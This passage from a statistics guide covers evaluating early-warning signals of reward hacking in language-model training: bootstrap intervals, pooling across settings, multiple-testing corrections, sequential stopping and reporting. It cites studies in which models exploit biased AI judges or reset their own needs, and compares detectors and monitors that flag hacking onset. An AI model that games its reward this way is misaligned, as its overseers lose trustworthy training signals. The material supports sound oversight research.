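With about 20 or more runs, the data begin to show the shape of the distribution, which the studentized bootstrap can use. The percentile bootstrap also becomes acceptable, although a sensible minimum for testing a difference with it is 50 runs per group, the limit given by Colas and colleagues.

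For a claim about early warning, the last column matters most, because a developer has to act on the alarm in a single run. The smallest lead is also the easiest result to compare with the lead time the developer needs. If repairing the grader takes 20 training steps and the smallest of eight leads is −10, the data include a run in which the warning would have come too late.

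## Combining runs from several models, environments and exploits

Few teams have the budget for 29 hacking runs of one recipe, but many train a few seeds in each of several settings. A *setting* is one combination of model, environment and exploit, and all the runs in it share a recipe. Pooling these runs gives a larger sample and tests whether a precursor works under more than one recipe. However, three seeds in each of six settings mainly provide evidence about those six, a small sample of the settings where someone might use the precursor.

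Two teams that name the same algorithm may be working in different settings without noticing, because their implementations can differ. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (Hundal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) compared five implementations of PPO, a popular training algorithm, on 56 Atari games. Three reached superhuman scores in half of their runs, while the other two did so in less than 15%.

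### Eighteen runs in six settings

Suppose a team measures these lead times, with three hacking runs in each setting:

| Setting | Lead times | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20, 40, 90 | 50 |
| B | 10, 30, 50 | 30 |
| C | 50, 70, 120 | 80 |
| D | −40, −10, 20 | −10 |
| E | −10, 20, 50 | 20 |
| F | −10, 10, 30 | 10 |

The overall mean is 30 steps, but its confidence interval depends on which settings the claim covers. If the claim is only about these six settings, the seeds are the only source of uncertainty. The standard deviation within settings is 29.4 steps, so the standard error is 29.4/√18, or 6.9 steps, and the t interval is 15 to 45 steps.

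If the claim is about settings like these in general, each setting supplies one observation, its mean. The six means have a standard deviation of 31.6 steps, so the standard error is 31.6/√6, or 12.9 steps, and the interval is −3 to 63 steps. The 18 runs are therefore enough to conclude that the precursor leads on average in these six settings, but not across such settings in general. Treating all 18 runs as independent gives an interval of 11 to 49 steps, which is wrong for both claims.

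The wider interval also assumes that the six settings are like a random sample. Researchers usually choose settings where hacking is easy to produce, and no formula corrects for that choice.

### The Atari study behind the standard method

The standard way to combine runs across tasks comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021), which studies a benchmark of 26 Atari games that allows an algorithm only two to three hours of play per game. Most published results on this benchmark used three or five runs per game. Agarwal and colleagues trained five published algorithms 100 times on each game, and did 18,200 runs in total, including additional experiments.

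Papers usually ranked algorithms by their median score across games. When Agarwal and colleagues repeatedly drew small sets of runs from their 100, this median varied so much that some published rankings were probably wrong. For example, the algorithm DER may be better than OTR, although the published scores ranked OTR higher. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that reliable medians on this benchmark would require 50 to 100 runs per game.

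Some rankings also depended on how researchers chose the score to report. The paper on an algorithm called CURL reported the best score from ten evaluations during training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, its score was far higher than CURL's published one.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends three tools. The *stratified bootstrap* redraws runs with replacement separately within each game, so every game keeps its original number of runs. The *performance profile* is a curve showing the share of runs above each possible score. The third tool is a set of more reliable overall scores, chiefly the interquartile mean of all runs from all games. This mean is less sensitive to extreme scores than the ordinary mean and needs far fewer runs than the median to detect the same improvement.

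To compare two algorithms, they also suggest the *probability of improvement*. For each game, they take all pairs of runs, one from each algorithm, and compute the share in which the new algorithm scores higher, counting ties as half. They then average these shares over games. On Procgen, a set of 16 games, many algorithms that their developers had presented as improvements had only a 50% to 70% probability of beating the older one.

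For early warnings, the interquartile mean again leaves out the late alarms. In the invented example, it drops all four and gives 28 steps.

### Why ten runs per game are not ten runs

Agarwal and colleagues also tested the coverage of their intervals. They trained DER 200 times on each game, drew 10,000 smaller sets of runs, and counted how often a set's 95% interval contained the score from all 200 runs. The percentile bootstrap intervals were accurate with about ten runs per game but too narrow with three.

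Much of this comes from the bootstrap's usual underestimate of the standard error, by a factor of √((*n* − 1)/*n*), where *n* is the number of runs per game. Adding games therefore does not help. For a mean over many games, a nominal 95% interval would cover the true value about 89% of the time with three runs per game, 92% with five and 94% with ten. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) uses this method with three seeds on each of 56 games and 50,000 resamples. Having that many games and resamples would not remove the error, but multiplying the interval's width by √(3/2), or 1.22, would roughly correct it for a mean.

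*Position* (2024), a critique of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, also warns that bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow, and uses them only to find a lower bound on the number of runs a comparison needs.

The result for ten runs does not apply to a study of one precursor in one environment. Ten runs on each of 26 games make 260 runs, and averaging over that many brings the distribution of the overall score close to a bell curve. A mean lead time from one environment would average over only ten. The intervals that Agarwal and colleagues computed for single games are the right comparison. Those needed at least 20 to 30 runs, and for many games coverage was still below 95% with 30.

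Even those figures are slightly optimistic, because each small set came from the same 200 runs used to calculate the "true" score. With 30 runs, this overlap makes the typical error about 8% smaller than it would be with fresh runs. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* cites this study for its advice on bootstrap intervals, but the evidence supports that advice only for scores averaged over many tasks.

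### Choosing what to resample

The stratified bootstrap keeps the settings fixed, so it can support claims only about those settings. A *cluster bootstrap* redraws whole settings, keeping each setting's runs together. A *hierarchical bootstrap* redraws settings and then the runs within each chosen setting. *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation* describes the difference for repeated blood tests on the same pigs. *Application of the hierarchical bootstrap to multi-level data in neuroscience* (Saravanan, Berman and Sober, 2020) applies the hierarchical version to recordings of many neurons in several animals.

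| Claim | Method | 95% interval for the mean lead |
|---|---|---|
| These six settings | t interval | 15 to 45 |
| These six settings | Stratified bootstrap | 19 to 41 |
| Settings in general | t interval on the six means | −3 to 63 |
| Settings in general | Cluster bootstrap | 8 to 53 |
| Settings in general | Hierarchical bootstrap | about 6 to 57 |

The hierarchical interval is slightly wider than the cluster interval because it counts some of the seed variation twice. The six observed means already include noise from having only three runs per setting, and redrawing the runs adds more. Both bootstrap intervals exclude zero, but the t interval includes it. The t interval is the safer choice because there are only six settings.

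A paper that reports a "hierarchical" bootstrap should list the levels it resampled, because the word alone doesn't specify them. *Completion at the Boundary (CaB)* (2026), for example, uses it for a bootstrap that resamples test episodes within each task but not the tasks themselves, which is a stratified bootstrap by the definitions above.

A confidence interval can be much too narrow if the resampling leaves out a level of the data. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, simulated tests of AI agents that operate phone apps. Each app had several types of task, each task had several starting configurations, and the agent attempted each configuration several times. When only the attempts were resampled, nominal 95% intervals contained the true score 17% of the time. Resampling configurations as well raised coverage to 56%, and adding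 the types of task raised it to 95%. The researchers chose the 15 apps by hand and never resampled them, so the 95% coverage applies only to scores on those apps. When Agarwal and colleagues did resample games, their intervals became much wider.

Sometimes every run shares the same test items. Beigi and colleagues, for example, compute their precursor from one fixed set of hacked programs, so an unusually easy program would affect every run. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) proposes a bootstrap for this situation, developed for 25 retrained copies of the language model BERT. It resamples the seeds and the test items separately, then scores every chosen seed on the same chosen items. For a precursor, this would include the uncertainty from the choice of programs, which resampling only the runs would miss.

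### When there are only a few settings

Economists face the same problem when they have data on many people from a few states. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, explain that the usual theory relies on a large number of groups. When the groups are few or very unequal, tests can produce false positives far more often than they should. A common precaution is to base the t multiplier on the number of groups, as in the interval of −3 to 63 steps.

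MacKinnon and colleagues also recommend recalculating the result with each group left out in turn. This shows how much the result depends on the choice of settings. In the invented example, leaving out setting C lowers the mean lead from 30 steps to 20, and leaving out setting D raises it to 38.

More seeds in the same settings help only a little. The variance of the overall mean has two parts:

variance of the mean = (variance between settings + variance within settings ÷ seeds per setting) ÷ number of settings

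The variance within settings is 867, and the variance of the six setting means is 1,000. Each mean averages three seeds, so subtracting a third of 867 from 1,000 leaves a variance of 711 between settings. Even with unlimited seeds in the same six settings, the standard error would fall only from 12.9 steps to 10.9. Spreading the same 18 runs over 18 settings, with one seed in each, would lower it to 9.4. That design estimates the average over settings better, but with one run per setting a team cannot tell whether an unusual result comes from the setting or the seed.

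### Partial pooling

A team may also want an estimate for each setting. Using only the three runs in that setting gives a noisy estimate, while using the overall mean ignores real differences between settings. *Partial pooling* is a compromise:

estimate = *w* × setting's own mean + (1 − *w*) × overall mean

*w* = variance between settings ÷ (variance between settings + variance within settings ÷ *n*)

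Here *n* is the number of runs in the setting. With three runs, *w* is 711/(711 + 289), or 0.71. The estimate for setting C falls from 80 steps to 66, and the estimate for setting D rises from −10 to 2. A setting with a single run would get a weight of 0.45, so a lead of 100 steps in that run would become an estimate of 62. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which applies such models to tests of language models, notes that partial pooling is particularly useful when groups differ in size. Group sizes often differ in studies of precursors, because settings in which few runs hack provide few lead times.

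A *hierarchical model* estimates the weights from the data. For reliability, the usual choice is the *beta-binomial model*, which *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) applies to repeated tests of an AI system. The model assumes that each setting's reliability is drawn from a shared beta distribution. Suppose that distribution is Beta(3.5, 1), whose mean of 78% matches the share of early alarms among the 18 runs. A setting with three early alarms out of three is then estimated at (3.5 + 3)/(4.5 + 3), or 87%, instead of 100%. Setting D, with one out of three, gets 60% instead of 33%. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) uses the same kind of model to keep tasks with few questions from adding too much noise to an overall score.

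Six settings are too few to give a good estimate of how much settings differ. In the example, the 95% interval for the standard deviation between settings is about 10 to 76 steps, so the proper weight for three runs could be anywhere from 0.26 to 0.95. A Bayesian version can include this uncertainty, but with so few settings the answer depends heavily on the prior.

Partial pooling also assumes that nobody has a reason to expect one setting to differ from the others. If the precursor was never designed to detect the exploit in setting D, moving that setting's estimate from −10 to 2 steps hides a real failure.

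### One run in each of eight settings

Wang and colleagues built CHERRL, an environment with planted biases. One AI judge scores each answer on its merits, and another adds a bonus of 0.5 when the answer has a particular feature. They used four features (certain words, a polite tone, self-praise and a fixed format) and two datasets (general instructions and medical questions). They trained one run for each of the eight combinations of feature and dataset, and the model hacked the reward in six of them.

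Their explanation for the different onsets uses an odds ratio from the first 60 steps. This ratio is the odds that a successful answer has the biased feature, divided by the odds that an unsuccessful answer has it.

| Bias and dataset | Odds ratio | Onset step |
|---|---|---|
| Self-praise, instructions | 0.53 | 478 |
| Self-praise, medical | 0.57 | 460 |
| Format, instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Certain words, medical | 0.91 | 91 |
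| Tone, medical | 1.02 | 68 |
| Certain words, instructions | 1.09 | 116 |

The rank correlation of −0.83 across these six runs has a two-sided p-value of 0.058. The runs may also amount to fewer than six independent observations, because two of the biases appear twice. For example, both self-praise runs have low odds ratios and late onsets, so they may reflect one fact about self-praise.

With one run per setting, we can't tell how much the seed affected each onset. If onsets varied as much as in Deng and colleagues' runs, with a standard deviation near 45% of the median, repeating the runs with onsets at 68 and 91 would reverse their order about a third of the time. The gap between 91 and 460 would be much harder to explain by chance.

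The two settings where the run never hacked could change the result more. The table of odds ratios leaves them out, but a run without an onset can still rank as the latest. The correlation would be +0.23 if both settings had higher odds ratios than the other six, and −0.92 if both had lower ones. A run with another seed might also have hacked in either setting.

Wang and colleagues repeated two of the settings with other bonus sizes:

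| Bonus | Format, instructions: odds ratio | Onset | Certain words, medical: odds ratio | Onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.88 | 316 | 0.79 | 133 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 301 | 0.91 | 91 |
| 1.0 | 0.95 | 262 | 0.87 | 70 |

The format run hacked 183 to 210 steps later at every bonus size, so the gap between these two settings is unlikely to be due to the seed. But the repeats do not support the odds ratio as the explanation. Wang and colleagues write that the setting with the lower odds ratio always hacked later, but their figures show this only for the bonus of 0.5. At the other two sizes, the setting with the lower odds ratio hacked first. When they calculated the odds ratios from the first 30 steps instead of 60, this happened at all three sizes.

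These repeats also do not measure seed variation, because the bonus changes the recipe. It may also change what counts as onset. One condition for onset is that the average bonus per answer reaches 0.08 to 0.12. With a bonus of 0.5, this happens when 16% to 24% of answers have the feature. If the thresholds stayed the same, 27% to 40% of answers would need the feature with a bonus of 0.3, but only 8% to 12% with a bonus of 1.0. A larger bonus would then bring an earlier onset even if the model's behavior were identical. Running several seeds at one bonus size would avoid this problem.

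### Ranking detectors on six runs

Wang and colleagues also used the six hacking runs to compare detectors that read a finished training log and estimate when hacking began. Their own detector, RHDA, is an AI agent with tools for analyzing the log. They compared it with Claude Code, a general coding agent, using several underlying models. The errors in the next table are the distances in steps between the estimated and reference onsets, summed over the runs.

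| Detector | Total error, six runs | Without the medical self-praise run | Runs in which RHDA with Qwen3.5-plus was closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RHDA with Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 114 | – |
| RHDA with Qwen3.5-397B | 167 | 166 | 5 of 6 |
| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 184 | 4 of 6, with one tie |
| Claude Code with Sonnet | 269 | 255 | 4 of 6 |
| Claude Code with Opus | 274 | 264 | 6 of 6 |
| Claude Code with Haiku | 420 | 118 | 5 of 6 |

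Claude Code with Haiku is last in the full ranking, but 302 of its 420 steps of error come from one run. Without that run it would be second, four steps behind the winner. Most of the winner's error, 82 steps, comes from the format run, where changing the thresholds can move the reference onset by 142 steps.

A sign test on the six runs can reach a two-sided p below 0.05 only if one detector is closer in all six. RHDA with Qwen3.5-plus is closer in all six than Claude Code with Opus (p = 0.031), but not than any of the other four. That result is weak evidence because it is one of five comparisons. The six runs are more useful for detecting large failures. For example, two simpler monitors, which judged a fixed sample of checkpoints one at a time, raised no alert in three of the six runs.

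Running a detector again on the same log, as Wang and colleagues sometimes did, adds no training runs to the sample. Their comparison also left out the two clean runs, so a detector that always reports hacking would have received no penalty for false alarms.

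## Choosing thresholds, signals and stopping rules before the runs

Once a team has stored the curves from its training runs, it can try another signal or threshold in seconds. It can also keep adding seeds until the result improves. The usual p-values and confidence intervals assume that the team made these choices without looking at the results. A team that looks first can conclude that a signal gives early warning of reward hacking when it does not.

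### How ten useless signals produce a perfect one

Suppose a team tries ten useless signals on five hacking runs, and each signal leads onset half the time. Each signal has a 1/32 chance, or 3.1%, of leading in all five runs. If the signals are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten does so is 1 − (31/32)^10, or 27%. A paper that described only the best signal would report five early alarms out of five and a p of 0.031. With eight hacking runs, the chance that at least one signal leads in seven or more is still 30%.

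Beigi and colleagues also had several candidate signals to choose from, because they measured three abilities both by questioning the model and by reading its internal activity. Choosing among these signals probably did not create the lead over onset, since all seven crossings reported from the two methods came before it. The choice did affect the size of the lead, which was 40 steps for the combined score and 142 for the earliest internal signal.

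Trying ten thresholds on one signal inflates the false-positive rate less than trying ten independent signals, because neighboring thresholds usually give similar results. With four hacking runs, a useless signal has a 1 in 24 chance of passing the re-pairing test at any one threshold, because its alarms have to come in the same order as the onsets. Another threshold adds to that chance only if it puts the alarms in a different order. If ten thresholds produce three different orders, the chance that one of them matches is 3/24, or 12.5%, compared with 35% for ten independent signals.

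If a team tunes a threshold to get the most early alarms, the lowest threshold always does at least as well as the others, because lowering the threshold can never make the first crossing later. A low enough threshold sets off the alarm at step 1 of every run, so the team also has to count false alarms or use a statistic such as the rank correlation.

*What Broke & Why* includes a rule that predicts a search agent's training will collapse once the agent takes more than 1.5 times its usual number of steps per task. The number of steps per task spiked about 15 training steps before the reward fell, but the guide describes the 1.5 threshold as a rule of thumb calibrated on the same runs. The 15-step lead is therefore weak evidence of how the rule would perform on a new seed.

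### Pilot runs and fresh seeds

The simplest remedy is to choose the signal and thresholds on pilot runs, then test them on new seeds. Patterson and colleagues describe this two-stage method for choosing an algorithm's settings. The setting that wins the first stage has often had lucky seeds, so its score there is too high on average. Testing on new seeds corrects this bias, but it doesn't replace a poor threshold chosen in the pilot.

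A pilot lowers the test's power if the team takes the pilot runs from those it already has, and uses more compute if the team adds runs. With ten hacking runs and a signal fixed in advance, the sign test has 74% power to detect a reliability of 90%. If five of those runs become the pilot, the power falls to 59%. A team that keeps eight runs for the test and adds five for the pilot needs 13 hacking runs. At the 49 GPU-hours per run that Deng and colleagues needed for their larger model, the pilot would take about 245 GPU-hours.

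*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) maps how much exploration keeps a model's answers from collapsing onto one, then retests its thresholds with new seeds. None of the 417 new runs violated the boundaries from the earlier experiments, although single seeds moved the thresholds between those boundaries by one grid step.

A pilot can be much larger than the study it precedes. *Probe with Participation Trophies* used a sweep of 1,224 runs to choose settings for a 55-run study. Its later analysis included 12 runs from another search for settings, and the paper states that those runs do not count as independent validation.

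A team can write down its predictions before training. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained small agents with a reward for satisfying artificial needs, and gave some of them an action that reset those needs directly. Before each of the last three rounds of experiments, Metoyer saved the predictions, tests and scoring scripts in a file and recorded its hash, a fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file. Calibration runs did not count as evidence.

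Nine of Metoyer's 23 hypotheses failed. In one of them, Metoyer predicted that 17 of 20 agents would keep using the reset action at a penalty of 0.1 per use, but only seven did. Readers can see such failures because the predictions were written down. But Metoyer did not deposit the hashes with an outside service, so readers have to trust the stated dates.

### Leaving one run out

A team that cannot run a pilot can choose its signal and threshold on all but one run, test them on the remaining run, and repeat until it has tested on every run once. This needs no extra seeds. In the second invented set, choosing the fixed-step alarm this way reduced its early alarms from eight out of eight to seven.

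Anything the team learns from data has to come from runs other than the one being tested. Beigi and colleagues built their internal signals from the model's activity at step 200, then applied them to earlier checkpoints. Reward hacking began near step 164, before the signals could have been built, so nobody could have used them to raise an alarm in time during that run. A fair test would build the signals on one seed and apply them to another.

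The eight results are not independent because any two of the choices share six runs, so a sign test on them is only approximate. To get a valid p-value, the team can shuffle the onsets among the runs and repeat the whole selection for each shuffle. The p-value is the share of pairings, including the real one, whose best result is at least as good as the real pairing's best result. This accounts for the correlation between thresholds without extra runs.

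### What a correction does to five or ten runs

The team can also require smaller p-values when it tests several signals. The *Bonferroni correction* divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so each of ten signals needs a p-value of at most 0.005. This keeps the chance of any false finding at or below 5%, no matter how the signals are correlated.

*Holm's method* gives the same guarantee and never keeps fewer signals. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The *Benjamini–Hochberg method* allows some false findings but is designed to keep their average share of the kept signals at or below 5%. It finds the largest rank *k* for which the *k*th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × *k*/10, and keeps the first *k* signals. The 5% limit holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive correlation.

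Suppose that, over ten hacking runs, one signal leads in all ten, three lead in nine, and the other six lead in seven or fewer. The sign test gives p-values of 0.001 for the first signal, 0.011 for each of the next three, and at least 0.17 for the rest.

| Method | Limit on p | Signals kept |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.05 | 4 |
| Bonferroni | 0.005 | 1 |
| Holm | 0.005, then 0.0056 | 1 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 0.02 for the fourth smallest | 4 |

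With five hacking runs, even a perfect record gives a p-value of 0.031, so none of the ten signals could pass a Bonferroni or Holm correction. Benjamini–Hochberg would keep the perfect signals only if there were at least seven of them. The re-pairing test can give a p-value as low as 1/120 with five runs, which is small enough to pass a Bonferroni correction over six signals but not over ten.

A correction also reduces power. To keep about 80% power for a signal with 90% reliability, a team that uses Bonferroni on ten signals needs 15 hacking runs instead of eight. The team can test all ten signals on the same 15 runs, so it needs seven extra runs in total.

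Large effects easily remain significant after correction for multiple tests. In Metoyer's last round, none of 20 agents solved a task with the reset action available, and all 20 solved it without. This comparison had the smallest p-value of the 20 tests, so Holm's method multiplied it by 20, but the corrected value was still only 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Another option is to report results for the whole grid of thresholds, which also takes no extra seeds. Wang and colleagues fixed their 12 threshold pairs in advance, used the most common of the 12 onsets in each run, and reported the full range. *EvalStop* (2026) tests a rule that stops a training job after several consecutive falls in its evaluation score. In simulations with five seeds, a limit of one fall stopped 160 jobs, two falls stopped 93, and four or more stopped hardly any. Reporting all of these lets readers see how much the chosen limit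 of two affects the results. However, a grid does not correct the p-value of the best threshold.

### Adding seeds until the result looks good

Suppose a team applies the sign test after the fifth hacking run and again after each new one, and stops as soon as p is below 0.05. A useless signal that leads half the time has a 9.9% chance of passing within the first 20 runs. With a single test after 20 runs, the chance would be only 2.1%.

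Each test is another chance for a useless signal to pass by luck. The team also stops after a lucky result, so it never trains the seeds that might have shown the result was luck. By the tenth run the false-positive rate is only 5.1%, because on so few runs each sign test has a false-positive rate below its nominal 5%. With no limit on the number of runs, even a useless signal would eventually pass.

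A team can add seeds safely if it plans every test in advance and divides the permitted error among them. Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues (2023) do this in *AdaStop* to compare algorithms. They train five runs of each algorithm, test for a difference, and add five more if the result is unclear, up to a fixed maximum.

Five runs per algorithm were enough to separate SAC from PPO on one simulated robot, while the maximum of 30 was not enough on another. Mathieu and colleagues describe the algorithms as performing equally on the second robot, but failing to find a difference does not show that none exists. With small samples, their guarantee also covers only differences between the score distributions, not between the means.

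### Wald's test for early and late alarms

Each hacking run either triggers an early alarm or doesn't, so a team can use Abraham Wald's *sequential probability ratio test*. To compare an early-alarm rate of 90% with one of 50%, the team divides the probability of its results at 90% by their probability at 50%. Each early alarm multiplies this ratio by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and each late or missing alarm multiplies it by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2.

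To accept a useless signal at most about 5% of the time and reject a good one at most about 20% of the time, the limits are

accept 90% if the ratio reaches (1 − 0.20) ÷ 0.05 = 16

accept 50% if the ratio falls to 0.20 ÷ (1 − 0.05) = 0.21

Five early alarms in a row give a ratio of 18.9, so the team accepts the signal. If the first alarm is late, the ratio is 0.2, and the team rejects the signal after one run. Other sequences take longer:

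| Late alarms so far | Accept with this many early alarms | Reject with this many early alarms or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | – |
| 1 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | 11 | 2 |
| 3 | 13 | 5 |

The actual error rates are 4.3% and 15%. On average, the test takes about six hacking runs if the reliability is 90% and between three and four if it is 50%. A fixed design with eight runs has slightly lower power, at 81%.

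Five perfect runs support a lower bound of only 55% on the signal's reliability, even in a fixed design, so accepting the signal does not establish that it is 90% reliable. An alarm that leads in 66% of runs only because it tends to ring early would also pass about 22% of the time. When runs train in parallel, the team should analyze them in an order fixed beforehand, such as by seed number. If it stops each run at onset and counts runs as they finish, the runs that hack soonest will be counted first, and their alarms will have had the least time to ring.

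### Intervals that allow repeated looks

A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one after each run, with a 95% probability that all of them contain the true value. A team can therefore check the results after every run and stop whenever it likes. A simple version for reliability includes every value that gives the observed number of early alarms a probability greater than 0.05/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of hacking runs so far.

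These intervals are wider than ordinary ones:

| Early alarms | Lower limit, Clopper–Pearson | Lower limit, confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 48% | 38% |
| 7 of 8 | 47% | 38% |
| 10 of 10 | 69% | 58% |
| 29 of 29 | 88% | 80% |

If the signal flags every hacking run, reaching a lower limit of 90% takes 69 hacking runs, compared with 36 for the ordinary interval. A team that already knows how many seeds it will train gains nothing from this method and should use the ordinary interval.

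### Crashed runs and odd runs

Excluding one run can greatly change the result of a small study. Dropping run 7, which had the only late alarm in the second invented set, would lower the sign test's p-value from 0.035 to 0.008. A team that has seen the results can usually find something unusual about a run it wants to exclude.

The team therefore has to set the exclusion rule first, and the rule should cover only causes unrelated to the training, such as a server failure. Even then, the team can keep the run and treat it as censored at its last step, or train the same seed again. The rule should not cover a run that crashes because its updates became unstable, since the recipe caused the crash and could cause another. Patterson and colleagues note that animal researchers sometimes exclude poor performers because they know of genes that impair performance on a particular task. Reinforcement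 learning researchers have no such knowledge to justify dropping a run.

The definition of a measurement can also exclude seeds. Metoyer tested whether agents began pressing the reset button more often before their success at the task declined. They did in all seven seeds where both changes could be timed (p = 0.008). The other 73 of the 80 seeds were left out, 17 because pressing did not rise and 56 because success did not decline. If success did decline in the 17 seeds with no rise in pressing, the signal gave warning in only 7 of 24 seeds.

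### When sharing seeds helps

Teams that compare two recipes often train both with the same list of seeds. Henderson and colleagues used one preset list for all their experiments, which also prevents anyone from choosing favorable seeds later. Sharing seeds can make the comparison more precise as well, if a seed that gives a high result under one recipe tends to do so under the other. For *n* pairs,

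variance of the mean difference = (*s*₁² + *s*₂² − 2*ρs*₁*s*₂) ÷ *n*

Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard deviations under the two recipes, and *ρ* is the correlation between results that share a seed. If the standard deviations are equal, pairing runs by seed gives the same precision as ten times as many runs with separate seeds when the correlation is 0.9, and twice as many when it is 0.5. If the correlation is negative, pairing is less precise than using separate seeds.

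Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, ran an economic simulation with and without a universal basic income on each of 22 seeds. Across seeds, the results in the two conditions had correlations of 0.68 to 0.99. In one comparison, the paired interval for the change in a measure of wealth inequality was −0.052 to −0.027. Treating the same 44 runs as unpaired gave −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero. Sharma suggests that the seed largely determines which of a few tax policies the simulated government learns, whether or not it can pay a basic income.

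Language-model training may not have this advantage. Two recipes with the same seed can begin with the same data order and random numbers, but once their updates differ, the models start to write different answers and the same random numbers no longer have the same effect. The shared data order might still delay or hasten hacking under both recipes. But onset varied widely in Deng and colleagues' runs even when the order was fixed, so sharing it would leave much of the variation in onset.

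Pairing also has a small drawback that Sharma's variance formula leaves out. With five pairs, a paired t interval uses a multiplier of 2.78 instead of the unpaired interval's 2.31, so it is 20% wider if the correlation is zero and narrower only if the correlation is above about 0.3. A team should choose the paired or unpaired analysis in advance, because ten pairs with no true correlation can easily have a sample correlation of 0.5.

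### What to report

A reviewer can check most of these choices if a paper includes:

1. every seed the team started, with pilot runs marked, and the number it had planned
2. every excluded run, the reason, when the team set the exclusion rule, and the result with the run included
3. every censored run, its last step, and whether its alarm had gone off
4. the alarm step and onset step of every run, in one table
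5. the thresholds and crossing rules for both, the date the team set them, the runs it used to set them, and the results under other thresholds
6. every signal the team tried, including those it dropped, and any correction for multiple tests
7. each point at which the team looked at the results, and the rule for adding seeds or stopping
8. which recipes shared seeds, which sources of randomness the seed controlled, and whether the analysis was paired
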